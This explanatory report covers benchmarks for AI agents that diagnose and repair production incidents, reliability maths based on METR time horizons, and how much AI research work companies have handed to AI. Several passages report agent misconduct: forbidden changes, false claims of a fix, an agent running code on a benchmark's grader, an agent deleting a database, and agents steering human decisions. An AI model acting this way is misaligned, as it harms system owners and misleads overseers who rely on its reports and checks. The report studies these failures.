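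To turn the online shop's bad Friday into a test, researchers would first build a copy of the shop, with a checkout, a database, monitoring and a program that imitates customers. Most researchers use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers and restarts the ones that stop. They would then cause the fault by releasing a version of the checkout that never closes its database connections. The agent would get a short description of the symptoms, access to logs and measurements, and permission to make certain changes. Once the agent said it had finished, or ran out of time, a program would check whether customers could pay.

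A benchmark is a set of such tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In some benchmarks, the agent gets recorded logs instead of a running copy of the system and only has to name the cause. In others, it can repair a live system, one incident at a time. In the hardest, the system runs for an hour or more while new faults appear.

### Naming the cause from recordings

*ITBench-AA* (Artificial Analysis and IBM Research, 2026) gives a model a snapshot of a Kubernetes incident, including alerts, logs, measurements and a map of how the programs connect. The model can search these files for up to 100 turns, and then has to name the smallest set of components that independently caused the incident. In the shop's case, the right answer would be the checkout alone, because the database failed only as a result of the checkout. Frontier models scored below 50%.

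ORCA-bench is larger, with 1,079 tasks, including 195 in which nothing is wrong. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks and note that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. An agent like that would take up more of the shop engineer's time than it saved, though the figure doesn't show how the best models perform.

Recordings are cheap and give every agent the same evidence, but agents can't try anything on the system. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that this leaves out the skills a benchmark should measure, such as testing an explanation and watching how the system responds. An agent can also name the right cause without good evidence. Fu and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.76 for root causes on Cloud-OpsBench, another benchmark of recorded incidents, but a score of only 0.38 for the evidence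 behind them.

### Repairing a live system

SREGym has 90 problems on live systems. The agent first submits a diagnosis in ordinary language, which an AI judge marks against a checklist of nine questions. The agent then tries to repair the system, and a program checks whether the fault has gone and the system is healthy again. On a sample of 100 diagnoses, the judge and a human expert agreed 95% of the time.

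Clark and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are coding agents, and Stratus, which was built for operations work. Each agent attempted every problem three times in a quiet system and three times with distractions, such as an unrelated program crashing and recovering.

| Agent and model | Correct diagnosis | Successful repair | Both | Both, with distractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
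| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% | 75.6% | 60.7% | 53.7% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% | 78.5% | 54.8% | 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 63.7% | 53.3% | 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 40.4% | 27.4% | 26.7% |

The distractions worked because agents tended to treat the first odd thing they found as the cause. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it was unrelated to the distraction.

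Agents did worst on 13 problems of types that earlier benchmarks didn't include. In one, a disk occasionally failed to read data. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's code every time, and neither proposed checking the disk. In another, a hotel-booking program gave up on each connection after 50 milliseconds and retried up to 30 times. Under heavy traffic, a brief shortage of processor time made every request time out, and the retries then kept the system overloaded after the shortage had ended. To explain this failure, an agent has to identify both the shortage and the retry settings, but no agent found both causes of any failure of this type.

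Claude Code both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new kinds. However, its score on the new kinds rose to 48.7% when Clark and colleagues added distractions, which should have made the problems harder. The two scores on the new kinds come from 39 attempts each, so the size of the drop between older and new problems is uncertain. The models tested are also no longer the newest.

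### Incident-Arena's two gates

Fu and colleagues tested newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on Incident-Arena, a set of 20 human-written tasks. Thirteen tasks use a workplace chat application modelled on Slack, six use the business software ERPNext, and one uses Saleor, which runs online shops. Some tasks give the agent only a few specific tools for diagnosis and repair, while others let it read or rebuild part of the source code. The agent has one hour for each task.

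A repair has to pass an outcome gate and a safety gate. For the outcome gate, simulated users keep working for three minutes after the agent stops, while a program measures errors, speed and the share of requests that succeed. For the safety gate, the program restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair holds. It also checks that the agent changed only what the task allowed and left protected data intact. Restarting the shop's database would free its connections and might pass the outcome gate, but the repair would fail the safety gate when the faulty checkout used them up again.

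Ten combinations of a model and the software that runs it attempted each task three times at every available reasoning setting, for 3,000 trials in total. The best configuration was GPT-6 Astra on its second-highest reasoning setting. Fu and colleagues give its pass rate as 64.3% in their abstract, 65% in their conclusion and 60.0% (36 of 60 trials) in a detailed chart. Thirty-six passes in 56 trials would be 64.3%, so they may have left out four trials in the abstract, but they don't explain the difference.

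The paper gives 95% confidence intervals only for each model's results across all its reasoning settings:

| Model | Passed | 95% interval | Most common type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 43.0–74.3% | Never said it had finished |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 38.7–69.0% | Stopped before the service recovered |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 29.7–59.0% | Stopped before the service recovered |
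| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 26.3–52.7% | Never said it had finished |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 24.0–52.0% | Repair did not last |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 23.3–48.7% | Made a forbidden change |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 20.0–42.0% | Repair did not last |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 17.3–40.0% | Made a forbidden change |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 14.6–38.8% | Repair did not last |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 13.9–37.8% | Never said it had finished |

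The intervals are wide because there are only 20 tasks, and one task can heavily favour one model. When new records and background jobs failed together in ERPNext, GPT-6 Astra passed every trial and all three Claude models failed every one. When messages in the chat application slowed severely and storage then slowed too, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of its trials and GPT-6 Astra passed none. If Fu and colleagues had written a few more tasks like the second, the order of the top two models might have been reversed.

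The tasks are not a random sample of incidents either, because their authors targeted gaps in what frontier models could do. Agents might therefore do better on an ordinary week's incidents than on these. Four of the paper's eight authors work at two companies, Abundant AI and Adrenaline AI, and the other four work at universities and a hospital. None lists an affiliation with a company whose model they tested.

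### Agents that don't know when to stop

Agents often found the repair easily but still failed the trial. They made their first correct change after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they made every change in the reference solution, but 672 of those trials failed.

About half of the 672 failed only the outcome gate. Some agents stopped while a queue was still draining or a program was restarting. More often, agents didn't clear up damage the fault had left behind, such as duplicated records. In the shop, this would be like restoring the old checkout without noticing that some customers had paid twice.

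Almost all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing things after a correct repair. In 38 trials, the agent fixed the limit on database connections and then raised it above the permitted maximum. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct change passed 72% of the time, while those that waited ten minutes or more passed 19% of the time. Harder tasks take longer, which could explain part of this difference, but the pattern held within eleven of the twelve tasks that had enough trials to compare.

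Fu and colleagues classify 1,948 failed trials, and a trial can fall into more than one category. The original fault or its damage remained in 809 trials, and in 782 the repair did not survive a restart or the fault's next trigger. In 756, the agent declared success while the service was still performing badly. It made a forbidden change in 448 and ran out of time or steps in 317. These counts are approximate, because the paper's results tables imply only 1,861 failures.

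More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, and the confidence interval for this increase includes zero. The cost of a trial more than doubled, from $1.46 to $3.38.

Fu and colleagues also built a task that nobody could solve, because a hidden process reintroduced the database fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 trials, the agent mistakenly reported that it had fixed the fault, because it had run a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. An engineer who relied on that report would have believed that customers could pay when they couldn't.

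Some agents attacked the test itself. In an early version of one task, Claude Opus 5 found a way to run its own code on the computer that graded the work. Fu and colleagues blamed their own design, which left out the instructions for submitting an answer. They could not establish how often agents tried to cheat in the final version. Of the trials that all four AI judges reviewed, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% as suspicious or worse, and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%.

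### From the right diagnosis to the wrong repair

*Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct diagnosis leads to a bad repair. The researchers broke a demonstration online shop in 302 ways and recorded what happened. Models from five Chinese families (Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM) then named the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposed a repair. A program compared each proposed repair with a list of valid repairs for that incident.

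With relevant examples to consult, the models correctly identified both the faulty service and the type of fault in most incidents. Even then, between 39.5% and 62.0% of their repairs were invalid, depending on the model. For example, models often proposed restarting the shopping cart service when it couldn't look up another program's address, which doesn't help because the fault is in the address lookup.

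These percentages probably overstate how often an agent working on a live system would fail. When Qi and colleagues applied a fixed rule for each type of fault to the correct diagnoses, only 59.9% of the resulting repairs were valid. Knowing the service and the type of fault is therefore not enough to choose a repair, which may also need an exact memory limit or network route. The list might also omit repairs that would have worked. When Qi and colleagues ran Qwen's 302 proposals on a live system, 146 (48%) were both on the list and successful. The same share were on the list at all, so the listed repairs seem to have worked, but the test doesn't show how many of the others would have.

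A live agent can also see that its first attempt has failed and try something else. In SREGym, agents with a correct diagnosis repaired the system 68% to 89% of the time. Agents with a wrong diagnosis still repaired it 22% to 62% of the time, either by trying a common fix for the symptom or by noticing that the problem persisted and revising their diagnosis. Similarly, the shop's engineer restored the old version without knowing which line of code was wrong.

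Trial and error can do damage, as PocketOS found when an agent deleted its database. Incident-Arena's safety gate would fail a repair that did such damage, but SREGym checks only that the fault is gone and the system is healthy. The 78.5% repair rate on SREGym and the 59% pass rate on Incident-Arena therefore measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean the newer models are worse.

### Agents against database administrators

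Most benchmarks do not show how well people would do on the same tasks. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It has 106 scenarios in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. The databases are live and busy, and a scenario may have several acceptable repairs. To pass safely, an agent must restore the database or remove the fault without breaking safety rules.

Human database administrators safely repaired the database in 99 of 106 scenarios (93.4%), and the best automated system did so in 19 (17.9%). The eight automated systems were six foundation models and two specialised database agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Across all their runs, they diagnosed the problem correctly in 32.7%, repaired it in 19.6%, and repaired it safely in 12.4%. They made safe repairs in 19.6% of runs on easy scenarios and 7.6% on hard ones.

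Two in three of these agents' diagnoses were wrong, so they usually failed before safety became the problem. In Incident-Arena, however, agents often made all the right changes and still failed. The models were different, so some of this contrast may reflect progress, but GPT-6 Astra would have to improve greatly on GPT-5.5 to come close to the administrators. The size of the human advantage also depends on how experienced those administrators were and how much time they had.

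### Sixty faults in an hour

An on-call engineer gets a stream of alerts, some of them meaningless, rather than a single incident with a description, and has to work out how many separate problems they represent. Tian and colleagues' SRE-Marathon benchmark, on which the best score was 41.3 out of 100, imitates this. About 60 faults arrive over an hour, at an increasing rate, and the system then runs for another half hour. On average, about six faults are active at once. The agent gets up to 110 seconds to work every two minutes and can leave notes for its next turn.

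For each fault, the agent earns a third of a point for linking alerts to the right incident, another third if it then finds the faulty program and what is wrong in it, and the last third if it then repairs the fault. The score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100, so an agent that correctly identified every fault but repaired none would score 67. Tian and colleagues halve the score if the agent attempts anything forbidden, but no agent did.

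Agents earned nearly all their points without repairing anything. The winner used ordinary rules to group the alerts and called the model Kimi K2.5 once per turn to diagnose them and plan repairs. A set of fixed rules with no AI model came second with 33.5. Claude Code and Codex scored between 8.1 and 20.4, depending on the model. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults on average, and some left customers worse off than if nobody had intervened.

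This result would be terrible for an engineer, but the test is much harsher than a normal shift. Each fault disappears by itself after four to twelve minutes, and a repair counts only if it comes before then. The fastest method had a median repair time of nearly seven minutes. In one run, Claude Code tried two useless changes, then a third that the system blocked, before choosing the right repair, which was to restore the previous version. By then the fault had only two minutes left, too little for the repair to take effect. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the schedule to stress agents, not to match a typical hour.

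SRE-Marathon also kept the cost of each run below $8 and used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, which are not the strongest models available. In runs with only five faults, a simple agent correctly identified and then repaired 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full marathon. Those shorter runs differed in other ways too, so the number of faults may not explain the whole gap. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that an agent that can repair one fault could look after a system for hours.

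### The work that these benchmarks leave out

An agent given one fault, suitable tools and an hour can often make the right repair for a few dollars. We can't infer from these scores what share of real incidents it would resolve. Researchers choose faults that are hard for agents, while many faults in production are familiar. But production systems are larger than the test copies, and their engineers may not have written down which changes are safe.

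Scores will probably rise, partly because developers can also train agents on the benchmarks. *DiagDBench* (2026) provides 6,940 database faults for training agents and 454 for testing them. Clark and colleagues plan to adapt SREGym for training too. If agents improve only on the kinds of fault they have practised, engineers will have to repair the unfamiliar ones, as Bainbridge predicted.

Even a perfect score on these tests would show only that an agent can do part of the job. Nearly all of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, focus on diagnosing or repairing faults. InfraBench also includes deploying and moving systems, and DevOps-Gym includes building and testing software. Only ORCA-bench fully tests whether an agent can recognise that nothing is wrong, although engineers often have to decide to leave a system alone.

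None of the 13 requires an agent to forecast the shop's Christmas trade, advise developers on a design or decide whether to launch the loyalty scheme. These tasks are hard to turn into a benchmark. Nobody can score the forecast until December, and the launch decision has no reference solution because it depends on how much risk the shop's owner wants to take.

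## How reliable must an AI be to run production without people?

The online shop's engineers make mistakes, so an AI could replace them without being perfect. How good it would have to be depends on how much downtime the shop allows, how often its systems break, and how long they stay broken when the AI can't repair them.

### Error budgets

The shop's availability target of 99.9% gives it an error budget of 43.2 minutes over thirty days. A target of 99.99% would give it only 4.3 minutes. An engineer who takes five minutes to wake up and open her laptop would already have missed the stricter target, so software would have to respond first, whether or not it is AI.

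These targets are shares of time, so how often an AI has to succeed also depends on how many incidents there are and how long they last. Suppose four incidents a month stop the shop's payments, and an agent ends each one in five minutes when it succeeds. When it fails, it calls the engineer, and payments are down for an hour in total. To keep the monthly total within 43.2 minutes, incidents can average at most 10.8 minutes, so the agent has to succeed about 89% of the time. If the shop has abolished its night rota and a failure lasts eight hours, the agent has to succeed almost 99% of the time. With a target of 99.99%, even an agent that always succeeded would be too slow, because four five-minute repairs take twenty minutes.

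An error budget also counts only downtime. A shop that was open all month but lost its customers' orders would have met its target.

### Twenty steps at 95%

Murphy listed "the Kanwat objection" among the possible limits on AI in operations. It is named after Utkarsh Kanwat, who wrote a blog post about betting against agents. The objection is that 95% accuracy per step is too low for an agent that must take many steps. If a task has twenty steps, each step succeeds independently 95% of the time, and any error ruins the task, the agent completes the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). At 99% per step it completes 82% of tasks, and at 99.9% it completes 98%. To complete 99% of them, it could make only one error in about 2,000 steps. Engineers call the rule of multiplying the steps' success rates Lusser's law, and daily.dev's *The Math That's Killing Your AI Agent* applies that name to AI agents.

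*The Real Limits of AI Agents in 2025*, a blog post by the software company Serokell, compares the same calculations with the claim that production systems often need 99.9% reliability. But if that figure means availability, it measures the share of time a system is working, and an agent that completes 82% of its tasks might still meet it if its failures are short or rare.

Agents also do better than the simple version of the objection implies. In Fu and colleagues' Incident-Arena tests, trials averaged 68 steps. An agent that got each step right 95% of the time and never recovered from an error would pass about 3% of trials that long, but the best configuration passed about 60%. That configuration either got more than 99% of its steps right or recovered from many of its errors.

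### Checking, retrying and undoing

Suppose a check catches nine in ten of the agent's errors, and the agent corrects every error caught. The agent's effective error rate then falls from 5% to 0.5% per step, and it completes twenty steps 90% of the time instead of 36%, with no improvement in the underlying model.

The check has to catch errors that the agent misses. Pan (2026), in *The 95% Reliability Illusion*, recommends having a second model score important steps. This model can be less capable than the first as long as it tends to fail in different ways. Checking early also helps. Kothari, writing for a workflow software company, imagines a purchasing agent that misreads a 60-day payment term as 30 days. Nothing reports an error, and every later step builds on the wrong number. Operations has an advantage here because the shop can count successful payments after each change, but that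 count wouldn't show that a repair had also deleted last month's orders.

Retrying helps less than it seems to, because errors are not independent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports how OpenAI's GPT-5 did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one success 97% of the time. For GPT-5, no number of attempts would have raised the success rate much above two thirds. However, if the shop could recognise in advance the incidents that its agent always repairs, it could let the agent handle those alone.

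Some actions cannot be undone. These include deleting the only copy of a database and anything whose effects have left the shop's systems, such as an email to every customer or a password published on the internet. A refund can reverse a mistaken charge, but not the bank fee that a customer paid because of it. Restoring the old checkout is reversible, because the shop still has the new version. Daily.dev advises sorting tasks by reversibility before giving them to an agent. The shop could then let the agent experiment with reversible changes and require much stronger evidence, or a person's approval, before irreversible ones. Even a reversible mistake takes time to undo, and with 4.3 minutes a month there may be no time for a second attempt.

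### METR's time horizon

Kanwat's argument depends on an error rate per step, but nobody agrees on what counts as a step. METR instead measures the length of task that an AI can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do a task and times them, has AI agents attempt the same task several times, and fits a curve showing how an agent's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. An agent usually finishes a task of that length several times faster than a person would, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

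*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Poleg, who charts METR's results, puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, or a little over four months.

The individual estimates are rough. METR's suite has only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. On its tracker, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

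The same proportional increase in human time may not always add the same difficulty for an AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the AIs than tasks taking two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

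### The constant-hazard model

To estimate a 99% horizon, we need to assume something about how success falls with task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest assumption, that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks, because a two-hour task is like two one-hour tasks in a row. Success on a task of length T is then

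2^(−T/T50)

where T50 is the 50% horizon. This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T50 as the half-life.

For 80% success, 2^(−T/T50) must equal 0.8, so T/T50 = −log2(0.8) = 0.32, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, the ratio is −log2(0.99) = 0.0145, or about one sixty-ninth. An AI that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would therefore complete 14-minute tasks 99% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be less than a minute and a half.

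We can test the model at 80%, where METR does have estimates.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by constant hazard | METR's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | At least 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min |

The model's prediction is too high every time. For Mythos Preview the true gap may be larger, because its 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), reads Mythos Preview's 80% horizon from METR's chart as four hours, still below the prediction. Uncertainty in METR's estimates doesn't remove the gap for Opus 4.6 either. One of METR's alternative calculations, which corrects for noise in the human times, gives 7 h 51 min at 50% and 1 h 30 min at 80%, a ratio of about a fifth instead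 of a third.

Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, which lets the chance of failure change during a task. That chance fell as the task went on for every AI tested. An agent that has not failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second, so it does better on long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts and worse on short ones. Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). He had already pointed out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same pattern even if the hazard were constant within each task, because the hard tasks would cause most of the early failures. Such a mixture is plausible because GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others.

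Short tasks matter most for the shop because those are the ones on which an agent might reach 99% reliability. If we draw METR's curve through the two figures for Mythos Preview, we get a 99% horizon of about four minutes. A Weibull curve through the same figures gives about two. When Ord compared Hamilton's fits of the two kinds of curve, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long as METR's. Both curves fit the data about equally well, and Ord called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

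### How long until an AI completes eight-hour tasks 99% of the time?

If the hazard is constant, a 99% horizon of eight hours, roughly one working shift, requires a 50% horizon of about 552 hours (8 × 69). Reaching that from 16 hours would take about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview to its chart, that would be around the start of 2028.

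Changing the curve or the doubling time moves the date considerably. The second and third rows use the curves drawn through Mythos Preview's two figures.

| Curve | 50% horizon needed | Doublings from 16 h | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 552 h | 5.1 | 20 months | 36 months |
| METR's curve | About 1,840 h | 6.8 | 27 months | 48 months |
| Weibull | About 3,700 h | 7.8 | 31 months | 55 months |

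These figures all assume that 16 hours is the right starting point, that growth continues at a steady rate, and that the curve keeps its shape as models improve. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends so far.

A newer measurement gives about the same date. In November, METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update based on public models. It adds much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal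 doesn't give the success rate. If it is 50%, a 40-hour horizon implies a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, assuming a constant hazard. The 99% horizon would then reach eight hours around the start of 2028, as before.

The largest assumption is that operations work resembles METR's tasks, which are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and security that a program can mark. If GPT-6 Astra has a 40-hour horizon and a constant hazard, its pass rate on Incident-Arena implies that the repairs would take a person more than 25 hours each. They probably take less, although Fu and colleagues chose hard tasks and marked them strictly. METR's November update also included work that needs judgement, and the models did worse on it. For example, the models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful.

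Success rates on real work are also lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of these tasks resemble operations work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% of the time at launching them.

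Assuming a constant failure rate throughout each task, and taking the middle of each range of task lengths, those figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly three to four hours in October, nearly double the March figure. At that pace, a 99% horizon of eight hours is between four and five years away, not 20 months. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. He estimates that AI completes real tasks 80% of the time only when they take up to about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

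Eight-hour tasks at 99% reliability may also be the wrong target. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces, so a night with six unrelated half-hour incidents is six short tasks. The shop might need 99.9% reliability on half-hour tasks more than 99% on eight-hour ones. If each shift were one eight-hour task, the shop would have ninety a month, and an AI that failed 1% of them would fail about once a month. Whether the shop could accept that depends on whether the failure was a slow checkout or a deleted database.

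### How reliable are people?

People would fail Kanwat's test too. In its March analysis, METR cites research suggesting that people get even trivial tasks wrong once in every 100 to 200 attempts. If each step of a twenty-step playbook had that error rate and nobody caught the errors, an engineer would get 10% to 18% of her repairs wrong. Shops stay open because engineers notice most of their mistakes, colleagues review risky changes, and releasing a change to one customer in a hundred first limits the damage from mistakes that slip through. An AI could have the same protections.

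People seem to recover from mistakes on long tasks better than AI does. In METR's original data, people completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Ord noted that they still completed more than 20% of twelve-hour tasks, whereas a constant chance of failure per unit of time would predict 6%. In Hamilton's analysis, too, that chance falls faster for people than for any of the AIs as a task goes on, and it did not clearly fall faster for larger models. Part of the human advantage may come from combining people of different ability in one curve, because the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

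An AI with the same error rate as the engineer would still carry a different risk. When she misreads a graph, the mistake affects one shop. If thousands of shops use the same model, and it misreads that kind of graph every time, they may all make the wrong repair at once. Murphy called this concentration of risk and warned that, when systems are unstable, companies would rely more on central platforms that respond in correlated ways. A success rate averaged over separate tests doesn't measure the risk of many shops failing together.

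## How much other cognitive work has been handed to AI?

Anthropic's models now write more than 90% of the new code the company accepts, but people still choose its research topics. In most other occupations, evidence about what AI can do comes from tests, and the results depend heavily on what counts as finished work.

### Code and research inside AI companies

AI companies have probably handed over more of their work to AI than anyone else. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) divide AI research and development into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do. They find companies have handed over most of the doing and much of the reviewing, but little of the deciding. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and wrote the report to persuade policymakers to make companies disclose more.

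The simplest measure is the share of code merged into a company's main codebase that was written by AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. By November it was over 90%.

This share doesn't measure how much human labour AI has replaced. Suppose the online shop's developer works out that the discount-code feature never closes its database connections, and tells an agent to close them. The agent writes all the code for the repair, although she did the hard part by finding the cause. The share also rises if agents only add to what people were already writing. If the developers still write 1,000 lines a week and agents write another 9,000, AI's share is 90%, but the developers have no less work to do.

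Another measure, a scale published by the research group Epoch AI, grades each task by how much of it people do. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI has full autonomy. At AL3 ("AI collaborates"), AI does large pieces of a task under close direction, while people make the decisions and join the pieces together. At AL4 ("AI leads"), AI does most of a task from start to finish after a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result.

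Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. It put more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above and found no category in which Claude was fully autonomous, so roughly two thirds of the work must have been at AL3. Pistillo and colleagues still cited the August figure in November, and the share may have grown since.

An AL4 task on Epoch's scale differs from an L4 incident at Google, where software approves its own changes. If the shop's engineer asked an agent to fix the checkout, watched it work and approved its repair, the task would be AL4 on Epoch's scale but L2 on Google's. But her approval might not mean much. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which researchers secretly assigned AI agents an option to favour, and the people working with them chose that option 86% of the time. Without knowing how often people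 would have chosen it anyway, we can't tell how much the agents influenced them.

Companies have also handed AI much of the job of watching for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that the transcripts people read are at most one in a million of all those on the company's most-used internal platform. These are safety checks, so the figure doesn't measure how often engineers read an agent's code before accepting it.

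### What is an agent-workday worth?

OpenAI reported in September that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, spread across agents running at the same time.

In November, the company published a figure of 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues treat this as the same ratio, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes it as agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. If researchers work five days in seven, 5.7 per calendar day would be about eight per working day, so usage would have grown faster than the two figures suggest.

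Running time is a poor measure of output, because an agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea still adds a full workday to the total. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on one mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equation. That comes to 110,000 eight-hour workdays, or about 440 years at 250 workdays a year, though a mathematician would not necessarily have needed that long.

OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organisation what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) ("OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own"). The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents are worth ten without, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. If a day of an agent's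 work were worth as much as a day of a person's, a team of ten could have given up eight people. But the question was hypothetical, and people may have been reluctant to give up colleagues.

Staff at Anthropic gave a much higher estimate. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research. In interviews and informal polls, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR also found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

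Both numbers could be roughly right. If AI made about half of the original work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole process would go about 1.9 times as fast. Training a large model can take three months or more, however quickly someone writes the code. Anthropic also reports that Claude spends about 80% of its session time waiting for human input. But staff may also have overestimated their productivity, and the newest model wasn't available for most of the year over which METR measured progress.

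METR's study is the main outside check on any of these claims. The companies choose their own measures and use AI for some of the measuring. Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its work Claude leads, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks. Even METR's readers have to take much on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

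### The work that agents still fail

OpenAI's success rates vary widely between kinds of research work. These are its estimates for tasks that agents completed without help, as reported by TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, Infobae and the Russian article:

| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
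| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run and serve models | 25% |

Some of these categories are broad and may include others in the table. Researchers also choose what to delegate, so a rate can rise because they have learned which tasks to keep. Still, agents did much better at monitoring a training run than at writing the software that serves a model to customers, though an operations engineer at an AI company might do both.

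Agents have replaced some of the help that OpenAI's researchers used to get from one another. OpenAI reported that researchers were posting fewer requests in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

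People also supplied most of the ideas. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas they named, according to Infobae. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, and one said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Those who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named.

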